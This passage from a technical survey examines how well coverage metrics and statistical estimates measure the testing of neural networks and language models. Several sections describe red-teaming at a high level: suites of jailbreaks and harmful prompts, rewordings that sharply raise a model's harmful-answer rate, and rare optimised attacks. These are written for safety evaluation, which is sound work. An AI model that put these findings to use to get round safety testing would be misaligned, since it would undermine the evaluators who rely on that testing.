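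A second defence is that the early scores were too crude. Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed NLC in 2023 partly because scores for single neurons don't capture how the neurons in a layer vary together. Causality-aware coverage, also from 2023, estimates which connections between neurons the tests have shown to have an effect. But finer measurement doesn't guarantee better results. Chen and colleagues divided each neuron's range into 1,000 sections for k-multisection coverage, and the score still didn't correlate consistently with errors.

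They had more success with surprise coverage, which compares the network's response to a test input with its responses to the training data. One version starts from the nearest training image of the same class, xₐ, and calculates

surprise = (distance from the test input to xₐ) / (distance from xₐ to the nearest training image of another class),

with all distances measured between activations. A high value means that the network's response is unusual for that class. The coverage score is the share of sections between the lowest and highest surprise values that the suite reaches. Another version estimates how rare the activations are among training inputs of the predicted class. That version had a moderate or stronger correlation with errors on more than half of the nine combinations, though its performance was unstable. Its results also depend on settings, such as the choice of layer, for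 which there was little guidance.

Coverage can also help guide a fuzzer even if the final score means little, though the image fuzzers described earlier gave mixed results. Coverage guidance helped DeepHunter find far more errors, but it didn't help make the person detector more robust, and BayesWarp found more failures than tools designed to increase coverage. Coverage guidance therefore seems to help some fuzzers, perhaps by leading them to build on varied inputs, but a tester can't assume it will help a new one.

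### Rewording questions for a language model

A language model computes new activations for every token, so the tester also has to choose which token's activations to measure. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, measured at the last token of the user's question, because the model has processed the whole question by then. They tested four open models ranging from 125 million to 27 billion parameters.

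Zhou and colleagues dropped several scores that were impractical at the scale of a language model. K-multisection coverage, for example, needs each neuron's range on the training data, and running all of that data through the model again would take far too long. Even saving the internal values for 8,000 questions took 5.2 terabytes. They kept neuron coverage, the two top-k scores, NLC and a score based on TensorFuzz's distance rule.

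The experiment started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 rewordings of those questions or 500 jailbreaks. The rewordings should add little coverage, since they ask for the same answers. The table gives the average percentage increase in each coverage score, measured in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

| Score | 500 rewordings added | 500 jailbreaks added |
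|---|---|---|
| NLC | 2.77% | 44.03% |
| Neuron coverage | 3.16% | 15.23% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.50% | 17.37% |
| TensorFuzz's distance rule | 24.09% | 45.88% |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 33.02% | 32.99% |

Top-k neuron patterns rose by the same amount whether the added inputs were rewordings or jailbreaks. The suite had grown by a third, and almost every input produced a new combination of top neurons across the model's layers, so this score reflected little more than the number of inputs. Rewordings raised neuron coverage and top-k coverage much less than jailbreaks did. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of the ordinary questions with rewordings instead of adding them, those two scores fell by 4.04 and 5.60 percent, as they should for a less varied suite, but NLC rose by 0.73 percent.

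Zhou and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage and top-k coverage are relatively effective. But jailbreaks usually look very different from ordinary questions, and the scores may reflect that difference rather than the model's failure. Two of the four models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass, yet neuron coverage rose more on Pythia-12B than on any other model, by 24.07 percent. To tell which explanation is right, a tester would need prompts that put harmless requests in the same unusual templates.

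The result also depends on which part of the network the tester measures. In the layers that process each token separately, jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by only 2.96 percent. Scores for different models aren't comparable. Zhou and colleagues had to set the threshold for neuron coverage at 0.1 for the smallest model and 50 for the largest, and NLC ranged from about 2,400 to 333 billion.

They also trained a detector on the activations, which distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary questions with an average accuracy of 93.61 percent. The detector could make a useful filter, but recognising attacks is different from measuring a test suite's coverage, which is supposed to show which inputs are still missing.

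### Errors and harmless noise

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, used a better control. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes, such as typos or substituted words. An altered text went into an "error" set if the model's answer changed, and could go into a "noise" set if it didn't. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in one question didn't affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. The two sets had the same size and similar kinds of edits, so a score that detects errors should rise more when the tester adds the error set than when the tester adds the noise set.

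Across decoder-only models, harmless noise raised neuron boundary coverage almost as much as errors did, by an average of 0.216 compared with 0.221. On Llama-2, one of these models, adding one set of errors raised the score from 0.450 to 0.675. Without the control, that increase would look like a strong response to errors.

Across all scores and models, Ren and colleagues report that errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than noise did. Elsewhere in the paper they give 0.28 percent, and the average difference in their printed table is about 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are tiny, so the discrepancy hardly matters. In the table, noise increased coverage by about 95 percent as much as errors did. Many of the differences between errors and noise were statistically significant, so they are probably real, but they are too small to help a tester find errors.

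NLC usually fell when they added errors. An altered text is often close to the average of the existing ones, and adding a value near the average reduces the spread. For one neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ over n inputs, the variance falls if the new value x satisfies

|x − μ| < σ√((n + 1)/n).

The paper prints this fraction upside down, which makes almost no difference with thousands of inputs. A modified version, NLC+, ignores any input that would lower the score. Its score depends on the order of the inputs, so two testers could get different scores for the same suite.

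### Scores as a measure of variety

The same scores were much better measures of variety. Ren and colleagues compared three suites: the 5,000 original texts, a suite of equal size made up of a small sample and many altered copies of it, and a larger suite with even more copies of the same sample. The correct order, from most to least varied, was the original texts, the larger suite of copies, then the smaller one.

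On classification tasks, the scores are reported to put the suites in the correct order in 26 of 33 combinations of score, setting and model. One of these 26, NLC+ on the T5 model, doesn't match the printed results, which are 0.479 for the original texts and 0.481 for the larger set of copies. The count should therefore be 25, unless the printed numbers contain a mistake. Random ordering would be right about one time in six, or five to six times in 33, so the scores clearly detect something about variety. On text-generation tasks, the scores put the suites in the correct order in 18 of 22 cases.

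Most of the failures came from NLC, NLC+ and neuron coverage with a low threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already activated 100.0% of the neurons, after rounding, in BERT, a small language model from 2018. The copies did too, so the metric could not distinguish them from the originals.

The scores were also usually higher for test suites with more categories. Ren and colleagues compared suites of 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two. The scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases.

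But these are fairly easy comparisons. A suite of 5,000 different texts probably contains many more distinct words than thousands of altered copies of a small sample, so a simple word count might rank them just as well. Comparing the texts' embeddings is another simple option. Since coverage requires access to every neuron, a tester would first want to know whether it ranks suites better than these methods, especially when the differences are subtle.

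### Coverage guidance for text fuzzing

Ren and colleagues also tested coverage as a guide for generating new inputs. Their fuzzer started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 altered versions, using synonyms, changes of tense and repetition. It saved an altered text for further mutation if the text increased coverage without changing the model's answer.

| Guidance | Inputs that changed the answer, out of 10,000 |
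|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The paper reports the gain as 4.56 percent in its abstract but 3.35 percent in its introduction. The table supports the abstract, showing that the share rose by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89 to 20.45 percent. No table in the paper gives 3.35. The combined guidance found 29 percent more of these inputs. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more inputs, which could easily be chance.

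At the unguided rate, finding 2,045 such inputs would take about 12,870 attempts, so the guidance is worth using only if calculating coverage adds less than about 29 percent to the time each attempt takes. Ren and colleagues report about 265 seconds for the combined guidance but give no time for the unguided fuzzer, so we can't tell from their results whether the guidance meets that limit. On text-generation tasks, the guided run took about 7,700 seconds.

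A simpler explanation for the gain may be that the guided fuzzer mutates texts it has already altered, while the unguided one seems to alter only the originals. Repeated edits move a text further from the original, which makes the model's answer more likely to change but also increases the risk that the correct answer has changed. A fairer comparison would let the unguided fuzzer save the same number of altered texts, chosen at random.

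### RACC's six scores

Most neurons in a language model have nothing to do with safety, so a score that treats them all equally will contain a lot of irrelevant variation. In *RACC* (representation-aware coverage criteria), Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure only the variation that matters for tests with harmful requests.

The tester first chooses a calibration set, by default 100 harmful prompts spread evenly over the categories of harm under test. The model reads each prompt, and RACC records its activations in four middle layers. For each layer, principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these activations vary most. RACC keeps 64 directions and measures how far a new prompt x lies along each one:

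fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀),

where h(x) is the list of activations for the prompt, μ₀ is the average list for the calibration set, and vⱼ is the j-th direction. For example, if there were only two neurons, with h(x) − μ₀ = (3, 1) and vⱼ = (0.8, 0.6), the result would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. This replaces several thousand activations per layer with 64 numbers.

Wei and colleagues calculate six scores from these numbers, three for single directions and three for combinations. RACC also sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters for two of the scores.

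| Score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Directions on which at least one prompt exceeds 5.0 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Bands of values reached, with ten bands for each direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters that are the nearest one for at least one prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions on which the same prompt exceeds 2.5 |
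| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with a prompt that is nearest to them but more than 8.0 away |

Each score is a share of the possible total. With 64 directions, for instance, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs.

The formula is ambiguous because principal component analysis determines a direction only up to its sign, so vⱼ and −vⱼ are equally valid. A prompt with a value of 6 on one would have −6 on the other and would no longer exceed the threshold. Wei and colleagues describe fⱼ as a magnitude, which suggests ignoring the sign, but their formula keeps it. They also report a test with 128 directions, although 100 prompts can define at most 99 once the average has been subtracted. That test must have used either a larger calibration set or fewer than 128 directions.

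### What RACC's tests found

Wei and colleagues doubled the size of a suite of harmful prompts by adding prompts of one of four kinds. They used three open models with about 7 billion parameters each and two collections of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench. The table shows the average increase in RACC's six scores and in five older scores, including neuron coverage and NLC.

| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | Older scores, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Older scores, ORBench |
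|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Rewordings | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

The older scores rose most when the added prompts were harmless, because ordinary requests differ from harmful ones in many ways. RACC rose little with harmless prompts, and it rose less with rewordings than with new harmful prompts.

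This helped when choosing tests from a mixed pool. In one experiment, half the candidates were either rewordings or harmless prompts. When half the SorryBench pool had been selected, 70 percent of the prompts chosen using RACC were useful. The older scores reached 25 percent, worse than the 50 percent expected from random selection. Wei and colleagues compared RACC only with other coverage scores, so it isn't clear whether a simple classifier for harmful text and a check for duplicates would do as well.

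The evidence that RACC favours successful jailbreaks is weaker. The paper says that they consistently raise the scores by much more than ordinary harmful prompts do, whatever the settings. The tables for this claim cover one model, Vicuna-7B, with three settings for each of the six scores on both collections, and jailbreaks produced the larger increase in only 4 of the 36 cases. In the main experiment with Vicuna-7B on SorryBench, the average increases were nearly equal, at 7.63 and 7.62 percent, so the advantage in the table above comes from the other models and from ORBench.

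### Thoroughness or resemblance

RACC's directions come only from harmful prompts, so they describe how harmful prompts differ from one another. They are likely to miss what all the calibration prompts have in common, which may include being harmful, because it varies little within the set. Wei and colleagues' examples look like topics, with one direction each for weapons, harassment at work and self-harm.

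A harmless question on one of these topics could therefore score highly. The prompt that added most to pairwise concept coverage asked how the model protects user data from hackers. It exceeded the threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs, although a model would have no reason to refuse it. The harmless prompts in the main experiment were general instructions, so they don't test whether harmless questions on these topics are mistaken for harmful ones.

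Wei and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on resemblance to the calibration set. They divided the ten categories in ORBench into five pairs and calibrated RACC on one pair at a time. They then scored three suites, each with 100 prompts from two categories. The average score was 10.13 percent lower when one of the two categories was missing from the calibration set than when both were present, and 25.10 percent lower when both were missing.

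Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that RACC measures the specific concepts the tester calibrated it on. That is a fair reading, but it also means the score isn't a general measure of thoroughness. All three suites had the same size and number of categories, and the one that covered entirely different risks scored lowest. Even cluster boundary coverage, which is meant to rise when prompts fall far from the known clusters, was 43 percent lower for that suite.

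In another experiment, suites of 100 prompts scored 52 percent higher on average with ten categories than with two. The increase could reflect greater variety or, if the calibration set covered all ten categories as in the standard setup, closer resemblance to that set.

A tester could check whether RACC measures more than resemblance to its calibration set by calibrating it on some kinds of harm and scoring many test suites of equal size. If the higher-scoring suites also revealed more failures in the kinds of harm left out of calibration, that would be some evidence that the score reflects risks nobody had listed. Wei and colleagues didn't run this test.

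RACC is more convincing as a way to check prompts against a list the tester already has. If a team calibrates it on ten kinds of harm, a low score may show that a large set of unlabelled prompts contains almost nothing about one of them. If the prompts are already labelled by category, the team can find the same gap by counting the prompts in each category, without looking inside the model.

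## Coverage measured from outside the model, and estimates of what was missed

Many testers can't read a model's activations because they reach it through a company's web service. They can still measure their tests' coverage of the inputs, the documents the system retrieves or its written requirements. Most of these scores show gaps in the testing of a predefined list of items. They don't measure residual risk, the chance that the system still fails in ways the testing hasn't shown. Statistical methods can estimate part of that risk, but only if the tests resemble the inputs that users will send.

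### Categories and combinations

The simplest coverage score comes from a grid. If a team lists ten kinds of failure, five styles of message and four languages, the grid has 200 cells, and coverage is the share of them with at least one test. Rainbow Teaming uses such a grid to keep its stored failures varied. But the coverage score counts a cell with one run the same as a cell with 500. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent in every cell, at 95 percent confidence for each, would take 299 runs per cell, or 59,800 in total.

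Each new feature multiplies the number of cells. Combination coverage keeps the number of tests down by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. Suppose a refund request has three features with two values each:

| Test | Item | Bought | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle | 20 days ago | Polite |
| 2 | Kettle | 40 days ago | Angry |
| 3 | Gift card | 20 days ago | Angry |
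| 4 | Gift card | 40 days ago | Polite |

There are eight possible requests. The features form three pairs (item and date, item and tone, date and tone), and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 12 combinations to cover. Test 1 covers three of them: kettle with 20 days, kettle with polite, and 20 days with polite. Tests 1 and 2 together cover 6 of the 12, or 50 percent, and all four tests cover 100 percent.

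The number of tests saved grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with two values each allow 1,024 requests but only 180 pairs of values, and six well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Tests chosen this way can miss failures that need three values at once. If the agent fails only when an angry customer returns a gift card after 40 days, it passes all four tests in the table.

### Diversity and chunk coverage

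Diversity scores don't need a list of categories. For example, a tester can turn each input into an embedding and average the distances between the embeddings. A low score suggests that the tests are repetitive, but it doesn't show which inputs to add.

Systems that retrieve documents offer something more definite to count. The software splits the documents into short passages called chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding. When a question arrives, the software finds the k chunks most similar to it and gives them to the language model. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, define the score for a set of questions T as

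CC(T) = (chunks retrieved for at least one question in T) / (all chunks).

If a shop's policies fill 100 chunks and every test question retrieves the same three, chunk coverage is 3 percent, even if all the answers are right. To measure this, the tester needs only a log of the retrieved chunks, not the correct answers.

Kim and colleagues tested the score on one collection of hospital records and four of financial documents, with three chunks per question. They first compared it with three measures of diversity:

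- Entropy, which is high when retrievals are spread evenly over the chunks.
- The Gini coefficient, which is high when a few chunks account for most retrievals.
- Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of chunks that two questions share by the number that either retrieves.

For random sets of 50 questions, the average correlations with chunk coverage were 0.85, −0.88 and −0.86. This agreement is almost guaranteed, because each set retrieves 150 chunks, counting repeats, and every repeat lowers both coverage and the diversity of the retrievals.

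All the available questions together retrieved only 13 to 38 percent of the chunks, depending on the collection. For the hospital records, the questions included some that a language model had written to target chunks no earlier question had retrieved, but the total was still only 25 percent. The chunks that were never retrieved might be boilerplate that nobody needs or important text that the retriever can't find, so a person has to check them.

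Choosing questions that retrieved new chunks reached half of the attainable maximum 1.7 times as fast as choosing at random. It also exposed distinct faults earlier. Kim and colleagues report a 10 to 25 percent improvement on a standard score for how early faults appear in a run. Two results for the hospital records were exceptions, a gain of 0.7 percent and a loss of 3 percent. They attribute the loss to the model that wrote the questions, and report that it disappeared with a stronger model.

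The study's way of counting faults favours its own method. Two failing questions counted as the same fault if their retrieved chunks had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, so a method that seeks out new chunks will tend to find new "faults" sooner, even if failures are scattered at random. Repeating the analysis with thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 made almost no difference, but two sets of three chunks can only have a similarity of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so all those thresholds amount to requiring identical sets. A fairer test would group the failures by what fixes them.

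### Prompt coverage for written requirements

Another score applies to programs that a language model writes from instructions. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure the share of requirements in the instructions that at least one test checks. They use a language model to match tests with requirements:

1. Split the instructions into separate requirements.
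2. Ask the model whether a test follows from the instructions, and measure how surprised it is by the answer "yes" (the negative logarithm of that answer's probability).
3. Increase the model's attention to one requirement and measure the surprise again.
4. Count the requirement as covered if the surprise falls by more than a set amount.

In symbols, test T covers requirement Rᵢ if

H(T | Rᵢ⁺) − H(T | R) < τ,

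where H is the surprise, R is the full set of requirements, the plus sign marks the extra attention, and τ is zero or slightly below. Changing a model's attention requires access to its internals, so the measuring model has to be an open one, such as Qwen2.5-Coder. The tester doesn't need access to the model that wrote the program.

In one example, a function should average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version leaves out the −1 rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of this version, so its code coverage is 100 percent, but prompt coverage marks the −1 rule as untested.

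Tambon and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-nano write extra tests for faulty programs. In one condition the model saw the requirements with the uncovered ones marked, and in the other it saw the faulty program with the uncovered lines marked.

| Task set | Faulty programs | Faults detected, requirements marked | Faults detected, code lines marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 43 | 16 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 68 | 39 | 16 |

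The difference is large, but it may not come from the coverage measure. A model that reads a faulty program can copy the program's mistakes into the results its tests expect. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code coverage triggered incorrect behavior in 54 of the 88 programs but detected only 16 of the faults. A third condition, in which the model was given the requirements without marks, would show how much the marks helped.

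The score was also a better guide for small test suites than for large ones. In the statistical model fitted by Tambon and colleagues, 100 percent prompt coverage was associated with a higher chance of detecting a fault than zero coverage. With three tests, the difference was 39 or 15 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 7 or 9 on LiveCodeBench, depending on which model measured coverage. The difference shrank as the suite grew.

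### What a list leaves out

A tester can count only the categories, features or requirements that somebody has written down. Chunk coverage takes its list from the documents, which have the same limit. If the shop's policy never mentions cancelled orders, there is no chunk to retrieve and no requirement to cover, so all the scores could reach 100 percent without any test of a cancelled order.

Filling categories also distorts the overall failure rate. Suppose the shop runs 500 tests on ordinary purchases, of which 1 percent fail, and 500 on gift cards, of which 10 percent fail. The overall rate in testing is 5.5 percent. If gift cards make up 10 percent of real requests, the rate in use would be closer to 1.9 percent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). This correction assumes that the tests within each category are typical of what customers send, which is hard to check.

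Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, make a stronger form of this objection. They point out that most image test sets are quota samples: the developers choose the classes, then fill each class with whatever pictures they can find. For such a sample, the expected squared error of the measured accuracy is

E[ρ²] × ((N − 1)/n) × (1 − n/N) × σ²,

where n is the sample size, N is the number of possible images, σ² is the variance in the model's results, and ρ is the correlation between an image's being in the sample and the model's getting it right. In a random sample the selection doesn't depend on the model's results. In a quota sample it may, and the sample alone can't reveal by how much.

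They calculate that if ρ² averages 0.01, a sample of half of all possible images is no more accurate than a random sample of 100. From this they conclude that a tester would need to sample at least half of all images to be within 5 percentage points of the truth. This conclusion is too strong, because by their own formula ρ² can't be as large as 0.01 when the sample is a tiny fraction of the population. They are still right that collecting more images in the same way doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

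### What a run without failures can rule out

The repeat-count formula given earlier also works in reverse. If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
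| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test gives no evidence of that. The bound applies to live use only if the tester drew the inputs at random from the mix that users send. Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does, comes close to this.

If all 3,000 runs use one prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. A judge flagged Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1.6 percent of the requests when the model gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely token. When the model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

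Some of that increase could be due to errors by the judge, a version of StrongREJECT, since more attempts give it more chances to flag a response wrongly. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but don't estimate how many of these flags were wrong.

Ten thousand answers per prompt is too slow for routine testing. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for ways to choose which prompts without a failure deserve more runs. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make a version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and give each harmful answer the weight

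(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on a hosted service.

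Angell and colleagues slightly reworded one request 25 times, and the most harmful version raised Phi-4's estimated failure rate from about one in a million to 19 percent. Passing many tests with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass with another.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

The zero-failure bound treats all failures alike. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed that testers borrow methods from ecology. An ecologist who catches animals in a forest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, each run corresponds to a catch, and each kind of failure, or each new program behaviour, corresponds to a species.

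The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, take one run out of the collection at random. Its failure would be new to the remaining runs only if no other run showed the same kind, and that is true of f₁ of the n runs.

Suppose the shop runs 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 40 failures of eight kinds:

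| Times seen | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| Once | 3 |
| Twice | 1 |
| More than twice | 4 |

The estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind is 3/10,000, so the shop can expect to wait about 3,300 runs for one. The 3/10,000 is the combined chance of all the unseen kinds, so it can't be used to work out how many there are or how much harm they would do.

The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts failures. If the tester counts all 40 failures as different kinds because their wording differs, f₁ becomes 40 and the estimate rises to 0.4 percent. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but unseen kinds may still exist. By the zero-failure bound, 10,000 runs can't rule out unseen kinds with a combined chance below about 0.03 percent.

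A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds as the number seen plus f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For the shop this gives 8 + 9/2, or about 12 or 13. Such estimates can be very unstable for language models. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports an estimate of 337 distinct units for samples on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, but leaving out one sampling run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. The lower limit of the Good–Turing estimate reached zero.

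Good–Turing also assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same source, which isn't true of a fuzzer that adapts its inputs. Suppose the fuzzer immediately tries twenty rewordings of each message that produces a new failure. Many will fail in the same way, so hardly any kind of failure will have appeared only once. f₁ and the estimate then fall towards zero, although the fuzzer may be about to find another kind. Its chance of reaching a particular fault can even rise during the campaign, as it builds up inputs that come closer to triggering that fault.

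Böhme and two colleagues studied this problem in 2021 for fuzzers like AFL. They found that the usual estimates were much too low, and that an engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign orders of magnitude too early. They also proposed estimators that allow for the fuzzer's adaptation. A simpler precaution is to run a separate random sample alongside the fuzzer and calculate f₁/n from that sample alone.

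### Forecasting the worst prompt in deployment

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include the one prompt in a million that makes a model fail half the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous that prompt will be from prompts that almost never cause a failure. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's failure probability p, however small.
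2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n should exceed, Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert that back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The paper prints the formula for Q(n) with a minus sign before b, but the plus sign follows from the line in step 3.

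The straight line rests on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It means that the logarithm of the failure probability shrinks by the same factor for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. The forecast keeps halving it:

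| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 32% |

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words.

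The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line forecasts. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

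In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheaper model or fewer from a better one. The forecasts were right in 63 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the more common answer.

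A deployment can be risky even if its worst prompt is fairly safe, because small probabilities add up. The chance of at least one failure over n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of a million prompts has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure across many prompts, based on 1,000 test prompts, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

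Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of prompts need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and their longest tests spanned about three. They also assumed that test prompts and live prompts come from the same source.

Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast using their importance-sampling estimates in place of the fixed sentence. They used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst failure rates among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were fairly accurate. This was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate individual probabilities, which could be used in such forecasts.

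Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test using toxic messages from real users in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 messages was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050.

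They trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the scores follow a curve instead of a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The forecast can also be far too low if live use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. No formula can predict the effect of those attacks from the ordinary prompts alone.

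This may explain why the forecast did better in the original study, where one model wrote all the prompts for each substance from the same instruction. Real users' messages are more varied, so the rest of a large deployment is more likely to contain messages unlike those in the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But when they left out a safeguard and kept the same split between test and deployment prompts throughout training, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from 11 percent to over 50 percent. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real danger.

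### Planting faults to check the tester

All these estimates assume that the tester would recognise a failure on seeing one. A developer can check this by planting known faults and counting how many the tester finds. If the tester finds a share d of the planted faults and also finds r real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

r/d.

Suppose the shop's developer plants 20 faults in a test copy of the agent, such as an order-lookup tool that returns old data or a wrong refund period for gift cards. The tester finds 15 of them, or 75 percent, along with 30 real faults. If the tester finds real faults at the same rate, the estimated total is 30/0.75 = 40, so about 10 real faults remain. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be from 51 to 91 percent, so the total could be from 33 to 59.

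That calculation assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that anyone could ensure this for a neural network, because changing a few weights may be nothing like failing to learn a feature of the world. If the tester finds real faults only half as easily as planted ones, the 30 real faults found are 37.5 percent of the total, so 50 remain instead of 10.

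A missed fault is more informative than the estimated total, because the developer knows what the tester missed and can find out why. The fuzzer may never have generated the right input, the judge may have passed a bad answer, or the stub may have hidden the problem. It helps if the person who plants the faults hasn't seen the tester's list of categories. For example, the tester might miss a fault involving a cancelled order because no category mentions cancellation. A coverage score based on that list could not have revealed the gap.
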